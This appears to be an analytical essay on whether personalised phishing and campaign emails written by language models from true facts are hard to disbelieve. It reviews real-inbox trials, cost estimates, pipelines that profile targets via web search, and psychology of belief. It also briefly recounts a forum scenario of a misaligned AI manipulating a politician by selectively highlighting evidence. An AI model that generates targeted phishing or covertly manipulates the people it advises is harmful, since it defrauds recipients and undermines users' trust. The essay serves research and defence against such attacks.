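# Persuasive AI-written emails that contain accurate information, and why they may be hard to disbelieve

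## The argument that accurate AI-written emails would be hard to distrust

Phishing means sending messages under a false identity to obtain access, data or money. Most phishing messages go to many people in identical form, but spear phishing is written for one recipient. Until recently, spear phishing took an attacker real work, because someone had to research the recipient and write the message. Large language models, the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do both. They also write campaign letters, fundraising appeals and other messages meant to persuade. Either kind of email can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. Several writers on AI have argued that such emails would be unusually hard to disbelieve.

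Two invented emails illustrate the problem. The first reaches Dana, who works for an engineering firm.

> Hi Dana, Priya is on leave until Monday and the Millbrook bridge survey is due at the county on Friday. You checked the March drawings, so you know the layout. Could you look over the new set before then? [link]
>
> Tom Okafor, Surveying

The second goes to everyone on a residents' mailing list.

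> Since the bus lane on Mill Road opened, four shops on the street have closed. The bakery's takings fell by a fifth in the first month. In March an ambulance sat in traffic there for six minutes. The council votes on Thursday. Please ask your councillor to vote against making the lane permanent.

Dana can look up all the facts in the first email and will find them correct. Priya is on leave, the survey is due on Friday, and Tom Okafor does work in Surveying. But Tom did not write the message, and the link leads to a page that collects passwords. The email is a fraudulent request, which uses true details to make a false sender or purpose credible so that the reader clicks, pays or reveals something. The story about the absent colleague and the deadline is its pretext, which gives Dana a reason to treat it as legitimate. The line about the March drawings is an example of personalisation, which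 means putting facts about the recipient into a message.

The bus lane email comes from a real resident who opposes the lane. But in this imaginary town, six new shops opened on Mill Road in the same period, the bakery's takings had recovered by summer, and ambulances now cross the centre faster than before. The email is one-sided because the writer chose true statements that would lead the reader to a false or unbalanced conclusion. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading someone with true statements.

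A call to Tom would expose the fraud, but the bus lane email can't be exposed that way because its author is the person named in the signature. Whether that email is deceptive at all is open to dispute. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They acknowledge that there may be no clear line between the two, giving the selective use of facts as an example.

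### The argument in four steps

1. When readers reject a message, they do so because of faults they can see: spelling errors, wording that could have gone to anyone, a claim they know to be false.
2. A general-purpose text generator removes those faults. It also finds true facts about a person or a topic and arranges them to suit a purpose, for very little money.
3. True statements survive checking. A suspicious reader who looks them up will find them confirmed, and may come away more confident than before.
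4. Doubt therefore has to fasten on the sender's purpose or on what the writer left out, and neither is visible in the text.

The claim that true statements survive checking is close to a truism. Dana could confirm Priya's leave in the office calendar and still learn nothing about who wrote the email, though checking would probably feel like diligence. The claim that people reject messages over visible faults is less certain, because it is an empirical one. They might instead judge a message by what it asks them to do, and polished writing doesn't hide a request for a password.

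The last step holds only for the text. A reader can also check the sending address and where any link leads, and ask the supposed author whether they wrote the email. Email authentication, a set of technical checks that a message was authorised by the domain it appears to come from, doesn't depend on the prose. So even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that a reader who has nothing but the words of an accurate email has little basis for doubting it.

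### Who has argued it, and what they disagree about

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) is the main source for the argument that AI makes personalised emails cheap. Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, to write a different message to each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament, drawing on public facts such as their party, region and interests. Each message cost a few cents at most. Hazell argues that attackers who must research every target by hand will concentrate on the rich and powerful, but that ordinary people become worth targeting too when the research costs almost nothing. Hazell also notes that requests for phishing emails are hard to tell from requests for marketing emails, so a blunt restriction on the model is likely to stifle both.

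Hazell's paper establishes what the messages cost to produce but does not test them on recipients. Their realism is Hazell's own judgement, and Hazell concedes that parts of them read as exaggerated or contrived.

An older version of the worry puts less weight on the text. Barnes, whose 2021 work on AI persuasion Jones and Bergen cite, doubted that a short exchange with an untrusted party would often change what people do in important matters. Barnes reasoned that evolution should have weeded out anyone so easily steered, and that political canvassing and propaganda have mostly had small effects. Persuaders have always lacked personalised time with each individual. A partner or a close friend has that time, and an AI companion or assistant could have it too. On this version, a single email from a stranger is among the least promising ways to persuade someone, although Barnes thought it plausible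 that better text generation would make short exchanges much more persuasive.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, takes this argument further. It describes a scenario in which an AI outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely. A busy politician has relied on the AI for months and has done badly when ignoring it. The AI now wants the politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The author suggests that this kind of persuasion often needs no explicit lying, only "highlighting" some pieces of evidence and ignoring others, and that if so, AI persuasion should be easier than people expect. The author admits to not having justified this claim strongly. The scenario also relies on forged material at several points, including a fabricated think tank report, so it doesn't show an AI misleading someone with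 accurate information alone.

A commenter on the post was unconvinced because politicians already have technical advisers who overstate the threats in their own field or lean to one side politically. The commenter wrote that these advisers have some influence without being "extremely persuasive", and that democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause roughly similar trouble, unless matters become so complicated that decision makers can no longer follow them and have to defer. The author replied that human advisers could seldom reach many decision makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the thinking about whether the advice was true. An AI that also summarises the documents and filters the news would take over part of that thinking. The commenter accepted much of this for very capable systems, but said the problem was then the temptation to defer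 to a competent machine and had little to do with persuasion.

The commenter's argument is more convincing when the email comes from a stranger. The bus lane campaigner has no record of giving good advice and no control over what else the residents read. Lobbyists and press officers have always chosen favourable facts. If AI makes one-sided arguments more dangerous, it must do so through the supply of facts, and Jones and Bergen give reasons both to expect this and to doubt it. A model has been exposed to far more little-known information than any one person, and can select what suits a given reader. However, it may not improve on the best messages people already write, and messages from opposing camps may cancel each other out.

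### Why disbelief may take effort

Every version of the argument is stronger if readers believe what they read by default and need extra effort to doubt it. The classic evidence comes from *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, by the psychologists Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), which compares Descartes's and Spinoza's accounts of belief. Descartes held that the mind first considers an idea neutrally and then judges it true or false. Spinoza held that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step. Unlike Descartes's account, Spinoza's predicts that interrupted readers will mistake false statements for true ones, but not true statements for false ones.

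Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they were learning words of the Hopi language. Statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". The Hopi words were nonsense, so nobody could know the answers beforehand. On some trials a tone sounded just after the verdict, and the student had to press a button at once. In a later test, the interruption made no real difference to true statements, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false statements, the rate fell from 55% to 35%. When shown statements they had never seen, students called 8% of them false and only 3% true, so they were not simply guessing "true" when unsure. The data are limited, because each student saw only two interrupted statements marked false.

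*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), a follow-up that used material with more at stake, reports three experiments in which participants read false information about a criminal defendant or a college student. Those who were mentally busy or short of time tended to believe it, and used it when recommending the defendant's sentence or saying how much they liked the student.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine built a wider theory partly on this work. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they do not even consider that the other person might be lying. Levine regards this as sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and communication would break down if people needed a reason to accept every statement. The drawback is that people believe liars who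 trigger no suspicion. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a 2021 commentary written from the same standpoint, adds that laboratory studies overstate how well people detect lies, because asking participants whether someone is lying makes them consider the possibility. Without that prompt, according to the commentary, people detect almost no lies as they are told.

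If this is right, removing visible faults matters a good deal, because they were among the things that prompted recipients to consider fraud at all. A misspelt company name, for example, made the recipient start asking about fraud and was also evidence of it.

These experiments differ from the case of an accurate email because Gilbert's participants failed to reject false statements, and the two emails contain none. Dana would have to reject the unstated proposition that Tom wrote the message, and the residents would have to reject the unstated claim that the bus lane harmed the street. *Illusory implications*, published in 2025, partly addresses this difference. In its three preregistered experiments (the researchers had publicly fixed their plans in advance), people came across a premise in passing and later rated statements that followed from it. Someone who had read that the Tour de France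 has taken place every year since 1903 gave a different rating to the statement that it took place during the world wars. Ratings moved up or down according to what the premise implied, which familiarity alone could not explain, and the researchers side with Gilbert. Readers therefore seem to accept the consequences of a premise as well as the premise itself. However, the experiments tested logical consequences of trivia, and the inference from four closed shops to a harmful bus lane is looser.

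### The case that people are vigilant

Other researchers reject the idea that people believe by default. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication would not have stayed worthwhile for humans without defences against being misinformed. They compare trusting what others say to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to collide with them, but they keep half an eye on where everyone is going and look harder when someone behaves oddly. This kind of trust depends on staying at least slightly vigilant all the time. They also object to the idea that people become critical only when circumstances call for it, because someone who was not already watching could not notice those circumstances.

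They object that a student in Texas has no reason to make the effort to remember that a twyrin is *not* a doctor, because nothing follows from it for the student. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) that resembled Gilbert's but used statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father." With these statements, automatic acceptance disappeared. This objection is serious and bears directly on email, since a message asking Dana to sign in somewhere matters more to Dana than a fact about twyrins. It applies less to the 1993 experiments, where the false information concerned a defendant and participants used it in sentencing. A later review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, also collects evidence that people reject some information spontaneously.

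Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extends the argument to persuasion in general. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) argues that the old view of people as strongly gullible cannot be right if humans are reasonably well adapted, and that the experimental evidence points to working mechanisms of vigilance. In *Not Born Yesterday*, the book-length version, Mercier (2020) maintains that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers.

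The failed attempts at mass persuasion that Mercier describes are stronger evidence that campaign emails will fail than that phishing emails will. A campaign that wants to turn a town against its bus lane has to persuade a large share of the residents, whereas a thief who writes to a thousand employees may need only one of them to sign in. Phishing can therefore succeed even if most people are vigilant.

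Sperber and colleagues also distinguish between vigilance toward the content of a message (does this fit with what I know?) and vigilance toward its source (is this person competent, and do they mean well by me?). A communicator who expects the listener to resist a conclusion can get around that resistance by supplying premises the listener will accept. In the paper's example, Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve does not seem to have a girlfriend, and she replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy might well doubt her if she simply said that Steve had a girlfriend, but he can confirm the visits, and they make that conclusion seem much more likely. Barbara is sincere in this example, but the technique would work just as well if she knew that Steve was visiting a dentist.

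An accurate email is written to pass this check on content. Each statement fits what the reader already knows or can find out, so only the source is left to check. Dana needs to know whether the sender is really Tom. For the residents, the useful question is the sender's motive. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a reliable guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The bus lane email ends by asking for a vote, so any attentive reader can see whose side its author is on. To that extent, the fourth step of the argument overstates the difficulty, because the purpose of a one-sided argument is often visible. But readers can't tell from the email that six shops opened, because it leaves them out.

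Levine's own advice on catching liars has the same limit. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) tells interviewers to disregard surface signs, including how many details a person offers, and to ask what each detail means in its setting and whether it checks out. This is good advice against someone who invents details, but checking the details in the email to Dana wouldn't expose it, because they are accurate. Dana can still consider the setting and ask why Tom, who has never sent drawings by link before, is doing so now.

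### What a true detail is worth

In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival account in which people weigh whatever information they have, much as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would have them do. They find that the two theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour. The Bayesian account is useful here because it can be used to work out how much weight a careful reader should give a true detail.

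Suppose, for illustration, that an office receives 1,000 unexpected requests by email, of which 100 are fraudulent and 900 genuine, and that 540 of the genuine ones (60%) name a real coworker and a real project. How much the reader should trust a request with those details depends on how many of the fraudulent requests include them too.

In the days of bulk phishing, 1% of the fraudulent requests might have contained the details, which is one message. A request with the details is then one of 541, and the probability that it is fraudulent is 1/541. The details have cut the risk from 10% to about 0.2%, so a reader who relaxes on seeing them is reasoning well. Now suppose attackers can gather such facts easily and half of the fraudulent requests contain them. That makes 50 fraudulent messages among 590, and the probability is 50/590, or about 8.5%. This is close to the starting 10%, so the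 true details have lost nearly all their value as evidence.

| Fraudulent requests that name a real coworker and project | Chance of fraud when the details are present | Chance of fraud when they are absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 2.7% |

How strongly accurate details suggest that a request is genuine depends on how much more often they appear in genuine requests than in fraudulent ones. At first, genuine requests are 60 times as likely to contain the details, and afterwards only 1.2 times as likely. If attackers personalise more consistently than colleagues do, a well-informed message becomes more suspect than a vague one. In the last row, where attackers personalise 90% of their messages, a well-informed message is about five times as likely to be fraudulent as a vague one.

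Even at 8.5%, eleven in twelve such messages are genuine, so assuming fraud would usually be wrong. The danger is that a reader who learned how far to trust coworker details under the old conditions will treat the message as a 0.2% risk when the real figure is more than forty times higher, and nothing in the message will reveal the change. The calculation also holds the amount of fraud fixed. If easier writing raised the fraudulent share of requests from 10% to 20%, the probability in the second case would rise to about 17%. The calculation covers only evidence that an attacker can copy, so Tom's answer on the telephone is still as good evidence as it was before.

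### What should follow if the argument is right

If the argument is right, emails that a model writes from accurate facts about the recipient should do clearly better than generic ones, and about as well as those a skilled person writes by hand. Researchers usually measure this by the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test email. Details that were once hard for outsiders to find should help an attacker more than details anyone could guess, at least until readers adjust. In one-sided arguments, true statements should leave people with false beliefs nearly as often as lies do, and a chatbot limited to accurate claims should be nearly as persuasive as one that can also make false claims. General warnings to be suspicious should lead people to reject a good deal of genuine mail, since they can no longer tell it from fraud by the text, but checks on the sender should remain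 useful.

Sperber and Mercier give reason to expect instead that readers will change their opinions only slightly on matters they care about, and that clicks will depend much more on whether the request suits the supposed sender than on how well the email is written. Crime offers a test outside the laboratory. If true details are as cheap as Hazell found and as effective as the argument requires, thieves should already be using them on people who were not worth researching before.

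## Two trials that sent personalised AI phishing emails to real inboxes

Hazell showed that a language model could write personalised phishing emails for a few cents each, but never sent them. Two research teams have since sent such emails to real inboxes and counted how many recipients opened the link. In both trials, the emails' facts about the recipient were mostly true, but the researchers had made up the sender and the opportunity on offer.

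### A trial with 101 volunteers

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, but did not know that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would record their clicks. The team also tested language models as phishing detectors. They published a fuller journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, in June 2026.

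The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into four groups. One group received ordinary spam offering a research workshop for a fee, which the team had adapted from junk mail in its own inboxes. Everyone in another group received the same message, which the researchers wrote themselves, as experts on phishing. It invited students from any discipline to apply for research posts at a well-known university.

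For the other two groups, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write that person an email. One of these groups received the emails unchanged. For the other, two of the researchers could intervene before the emails were sent, and they changed the text of about half of them, usually by no more than a few words.

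The team itself rated 88% of the profiles as accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person. The sign-up form made it easier to find the right person, because a name, university and field together usually identify one person. An attacker using a staff directory would have much the same information.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
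|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| One email by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Individual, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Individual, automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The confidence interval is the range of underlying click rates that would fit the result reasonably well. The intervals are wide because the groups were so small that two more clicks would have raised a group's rate by about eight percentage points. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the gap in click rates between the spam and the automated emails. That gap could be between about 17 and 61 points.

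The expert email is the more useful comparison for the argument about accurate details. It relied only on the fact that its readers belonged to a university, yet it did as well as emails that a program had researched person by person. If true personal details made an email hard to distrust, the researched emails should have done better. But a trial of this size could easily have missed a gain, since the true difference between the automated emails and the expert email could be as much as 26 points in either direction.

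A formatting mistake makes the comparison even less clear. In 11 of the 24 copies of the expert email, the link covered the rest of the text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link may have caught people's attention, or that the error made the sender seem human, but they add that the difference may be noise. If the link did matter, the expert email's click rate would have been nearer 38% without the mistake, and the automated emails had an advantage that the table doesn't show.

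The rise from 12% to 54% also can't be credited to personalisation or AI, because the expert email also reached 54% with no AI and hardly any personalisation. The spam asked university members to pay for a workshop, while the expert email offered them a research post, so the rise mostly reflects the difference between a bad phishing email and a good one. About 40% of recipients in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that personalisation had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group, but the AI emails did not get more clicks than the expert email.

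Heiding and colleagues doubt that a single email would work on a larger and more mixed audience. They are probably right, but attackers can choose their audience. The staff of one hospital or the members of one profession have plenty in common that an attacker could exploit with a single message.

### The same figures in Microsoft's report

Many more people have learned of these results through Microsoft. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) introduced its annual Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025. Microsoft material gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, the report also said profits could increase by up to 50 times.

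All three numbers appear in the abstract of Heiding's 2024 preprint, so Microsoft was almost certainly repeating the trial's results and not describing attacks on its own customers. The origin matters because the figure compares 14 clicks with three, while readers are likely to assume that a number in a Microsoft threat report was measured across millions of inboxes.

Press coverage then changed the meaning of the 4.5x figure. PC Gamer's headline, *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, contrasts AI attempts with "human ones". In the trial, people wrote both the spam and the expert email, and the expert email did as well as the AI emails.

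### A trial with 7,700 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger trial. It was presented in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The trial tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its compulsory phishing training. A week before the test emails began, everyone received a briefing on spotting phishing. It told them to delete suspicious messages and not to click the links, even if they thought the message was part of the exercise.

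The researchers looked up each employee's email address with a search engine and found public information on 4,010 employees. Of these, 3,310 were to get an email personalised by AI, 100 an email personalised by a human, and 600 a generic email for comparison. The 3,731 employees with no public information could only get generic emails.

For the personalised AI emails, small open models running on the team's own hardware summarised the top five search results for each person, picked a fitting sender from a list of invented outsiders, and wrote the email. Most of these emails were about things such as conferences, collaborations and seminars. A senior security researcher wrote the human version using the same information and list of senders, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each recipient. The two generic emails were a password reset for the university's file-sharing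 service, written by a human, and an invitation to a survey about communication within the university, written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| AI-personalised | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human-personalised | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's headline click rate for AI-personalised emails is 10.0%, which is the number of clicks divided by the 3,310 emails sent rather than by the number delivered. The rate for the two generic emails combined is 3.9%.

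The GPT-4o email without personalisation did no better than the human-written one. This is weak evidence against the idea that fluent prose makes readers less suspicious, because the human-written email, about a password, was a competent template with few faults to fix, and the two emails contained different requests.

The human-personalised emails were clicked more than twice as often as the AI's, although the human and the models had the same facts about their targets and the same senders to choose from. Only 99 people received a human-personalised email, but even the low end of the confidence interval for the click rate, 17%, is well above the AI's rate. True information about someone is therefore only part of what makes an email work. The writer also has to choose which facts to use and build a believable request around them.

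The models in both trials are now well out of date, and those in Braunschweig were small even for their time. ChatGPT produced better profiles when the team tried it on a few consenting people. The 10% figure is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do cheaply with modest tools, but we can infer little from it about what the best current models could do.

### How much personalisation added

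Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised click rates 2.74-fold, but their headline rates of 10.0% and 3.9% give a ratio of about 2.6. The figures differ because the 2.74 pools the AI-personalised emails with the human-personalised ones, which had a higher click rate. Together they drew 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered emails, or 10.8%, which is 2.74 times the generic rate. Yet the paper at one point presents the 2.74-fold increase as what an attacker gets for about $120 of computing and searches. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the institute where several of the researchers work, gives 2.4 instead, which fits a comparison of the AI's 10.0% with the 4.1% for the human-written generic email.

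All of these multiples are probably too high, because they compare different kinds of people. Every personalised email went to someone with public information, whereas most generic emails went to people with none. Employees with public information were also more likely to click on generic emails. Of those employees, 5.9% clicked (32 of 547), compared with 3.6% of the rest (112 of 3,106). Perhaps more of them were using their accounts, since a larger share of the emails sent to them arrived. Among people with public information, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, from 5.9% to 10.4%. Because there were so few clicks in the comparison group, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5.

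This gain still supports the prediction that accurate personal facts make a phishing email more effective, but it is much smaller than the "almost triples" reported in the paper's abstract.

### Why more information did not mean more clicks

The gain was also uneven. The researchers split the people with public information into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the model had written about each person.

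| Length of profile | Generic emails | AI-personalised emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) |
| Medium | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) |
| Long | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) |

Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with short or medium profiles, but made almost no difference for the third with the longest profiles.

The paper's explanation is that the model used long profiles badly. When given only a few facts, it wrote short emails that stuck closely to them. When given more, it paraphrased, left out specifics and went off topic, so the email no longer seemed to be about the recipient. To test this, the researchers measured how much wording the profiles and emails had in common. In the long-profile group, 70% of the emails fell into the lowest band of overlap with the profile's most frequent words, compared with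 62% to 65% in the other groups. Typically, 17% of a long profile's words reappeared in the email, compared with 18% in the other groups.

These differences are small for something that is supposed to have halved the click rate. The 17% figure doesn't clearly support the explanation, because 17% of a long profile can be more words than 18% of a short one. The explanation is plausible, but these measurements are weak evidence for it.

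The recipients may also have differed. Someone with a long public profile at a university is likely to be an established academic, and established academics often receive dubious conference invitations. These recipients do not seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else. But those emails were about passwords and a staff survey, so experience with bogus conferences would not have helped. A third possibility is that errors made some emails easy to recognise as fake. The researchers mention that some profiles mixed up people with similar names, which could lead an email to credit a professor with someone else's project.

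Employees with only a few lines on a departmental web page were about twice as likely to click as colleagues with a long public record. This fits Hazell's worry that cheap research would make ordinary people worth targeting.

### What the emails cost

Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for commercial models to do the research and writing. Czybik and colleagues report about three cents, although their introduction gives a budget of $150 for reaching 3,310 people, which would be four and a half cents each. The paper's detailed accounts support the lower figure. The team spent $20 on web searches and priced 50.5 hours of computing at $2 an hour, for a total of about $120. The models wrote emails for all 4,010 people with public information, not just the 3,310 in the AI group, so each email cost about three cents. The $150 appears only in the introduction, with no breakdown.

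At three cents an email and a 10% click rate, the AI's emails cost about 30 cents per click. The human researcher spent seven minutes on each email. At $34.55 an hour, the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations, that is about $4 an email and $17 a click. At their global average wage of $2.25 an hour, it is about $1 a click. A person remains the better choice for a single target such as a finance director, but can't match the AI on cost when there are thousands of targets.

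The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is much less certain than these costs. Heiding and colleagues had no data on how often a click leads to a payoff, so they used rates from online marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. The larger problem is that in their profit table they count 30 minutes of work for every recipient of the expert email, as if the experts had written a new one each time. The experts' one email went to all 24 people, so it took 75 seconds of work per person, close to the one minute they allow for an automated email.

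Correcting this greatly reduces AI's advantage. Under the journal version's most favourable assumptions, a 7.9% payoff rate and low wages, the table shows a profit of about $9 an hour for the expert email and $342 for the automated ones. Spreading the 30 minutes over the whole group raises the expert's profit to about $277 an hour. AI would still be more profitable, but for a group like this one the advantage is about a quarter rather than fiftyfold. It would be larger if the targets had too little in common to share an email.

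### Why one trial found 54% and the other 10%

The two trials prepared their participants in nearly opposite ways. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails tailored to them, so they expected messages from strangers who knew their field. The Braunschweig staff expected phishing, had just read advice on how to recognise it, and had been told not to click. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who had received no warning clicked more often, so they regard their own rates as a lower bound. Heiding's rates are better read as showing what can happen when recipients have been led to welcome such emails.

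The offers also suited one audience better than the other. Many of Heiding's volunteers were students, to whom a research post is attractive. One said they were looking for a job and had a background in the right subject. The Braunschweig emails went to administrators, technicians and working students as well as academics, and many of them would have had little interest in an invitation from an unknown conference organiser. In both trials the messages came from outside addresses, and Heiding's participants cited the sender more often than any other reason for suspicion.

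Spam filters probably explain little of the difference between the two trials. Heiding's emails had to get past the recipients' usual filters, and the team removed or toned down emails that the filters blocked in early tests. In Braunschweig, the university exempted the researchers' server from filtering. But when the team tested its emails against the university's filter, the filter flagged only one in 3,949, so the exemption can't have made much difference.

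The baselines also differed. Ordinary spam drew clicks from 12% of Heiding's volunteers, while the generic emails in Braunschweig drew clicks from about 4% of recipients. Two earlier exercises at the same university, both imitating password resets, had click rates of 5% and 7%. The Braunschweig trial is a better guide to how staff at a large organisation would respond, because its sample was bigger and nobody had volunteered.

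Figures from a vendor are lower still. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, runs simulated attacks on its customers' employees. It announced in *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) that its AI had overtaken human specialists. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the AI was 24% more effective than the humans by March 2025, after being 31% less effective two years earlier. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives the click rates behind those percentages. The AI's rate fell slightly over the two years, from 2.9% to 2.78%, and it pulled ahead because the humans' rate fell further, from 4.2% to 2.25%.

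### What a click says about belief

Both trials recorded whether people opened a link, not whether they believed the email. The link led to a page explaining the study, so nobody had the chance to enter a password or make a payment, and there is no way to know how many would have. In the example from the previous section, Dana might open Tom's link to see which drawings it meant, then stop when a page asked for a password.

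People also click on emails they distrust. Czybik and colleagues invited everyone who clicked to fill in a short survey. Only 19 of the 498 completed it, though some others answered part of it. Those who had clicked on an AI-personalised email found it fairly plausible, but on average they also leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. Their strongest stated motive was curiosity. These answers are weak evidence because there were so few, and because respondents had just learned that they had failed a test, so some may have claimed a suspicion they never felt. They are still the most direct evidence from Braunschweig of what clickers were thinking, and they suggest that respondents were not simply fooled.

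Not clicking doesn't show disbelief either. In Heiding's trial, 57 people did not click, and only 16 of them claimed their gift card or donation within a week. The other 41 may never have seen the email. In Braunschweig, a technician could have believed a seminar invitation but deleted it because the subject was dull.

It is difficult to use either trial to support the argument about disbelief, because a message about someone's own work is more interesting than a staff survey as well as more convincing. If personalisation raises the click rate, some or all of the increase could come from interest rather than greater trust. Marketing firms also personalise emails to customers who already know who is writing.

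Sending genuine emails to a comparison group would help to show how many recipients distrusted the fake ones. If a real conference organiser had sent similar invitations to similar staff and 10% had clicked, that would suggest that recipients were treating the fraudulent invitations like real ones. If 40% had clicked, most of the people who would have followed up a real invitation must have noticed something wrong with the fake. Neither team included such a group, so the 10% and 54% click rates are compatible with a great deal of distrust or with hardly any.

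## Which true details make a fraudulent email believable

Neither trial controlled which facts went into an email, and clicks don't show what recipients thought of those facts. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) approached both problems by surveying 180 American workers. They showed the workers phishing emails about their own jobs and asked how convincing the emails were, and why.

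The team, at Brigham Young University in Utah, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant typed in their name, employer, job title and duties, the first name of a coworker, and a short description of a project the two shared. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote eight phishing emails to that person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it. The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

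| Facts the model received | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Using a statistical model, the team estimated a gain of 7.6 points from the lowest level to the highest, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 11.1. This gain is modest, since ratings at any one level typically differed from the average by about 30 points. For opening the link, only the highest level did clearly better than the lowest.

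The percentages are a poor guide to behaviour, because participants had been told on the consent page that the emails were simulated phishing. In Braunschweig, where the emails reached real inboxes, about 10% of recipients clicked on the personalised ones. The comparison between the four levels is more reliable, because participants judged them all under the same conditions. But like the two trials, the survey included no genuine emails, so it doesn't measure how well people distinguish genuine emails from fraudulent ones.

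Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. At each level of detail, about half would investigate. Counting those who would open the link, participants would have reported about 25% of the least detailed emails and 16% of the most detailed. Unlike deleting an email, reporting it can warn the rest of an office. The survey had no option to ignore a message, so some participants may have chosen to delete it only because they weren't interested.

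### What a coworker's name added

The survey fits the prediction that hard-to-find facts help an attacker most. Adding a job title, which is often on a public web page, made little difference, and the clearest gain came from adding the coworker and the project. The participants supplied those two details themselves, but a real attacker would have to discover them.

How the email used the coworker also seems to have mattered. GPT-4o chose the supposed sender of each email, which was never the coworker, and the researchers grouped the results afterwards. Participants would have opened 31.0% of the emails from a department or organisation, 35.1% of those from a named person, and 47.3% of those in which a named person mentioned the participant's real coworker.

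All 300 emails from a named person who mentioned the coworker had the highest level of detail, so their success could be due to the other facts in them. But 58 emails with the same level of detail came from a department, or from a named person who did not mention the coworker. Going by the published percentages, participants would have opened only about 12 of these, or 21%, a lower rate than for emails that named only the employer. On these figures, the extra facts helped only when the sender appeared to be a colleague of a colleague. However, the model chose the senders, so something else about the 58 emails may have put people off. Testing this would require an experiment that assigns senders at random.

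KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, a news story from September 2026, overstates the coworker result. Citing the university, it reports that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than messages from a generic organisation. The paper's percentages, 47.3% and 31.0%, give a ratio of about 1.5. The 2.3 is probably the paper's odds ratio of 2.29, which compares the highest level of detail with the lowest. An odds ratio compares the odds of opening the link (the chance of opening it divided by the chance of not opening it), and it is well above the ratio of the percentages when a third or more of people would open the link.

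### How accurate facts led to mistakes

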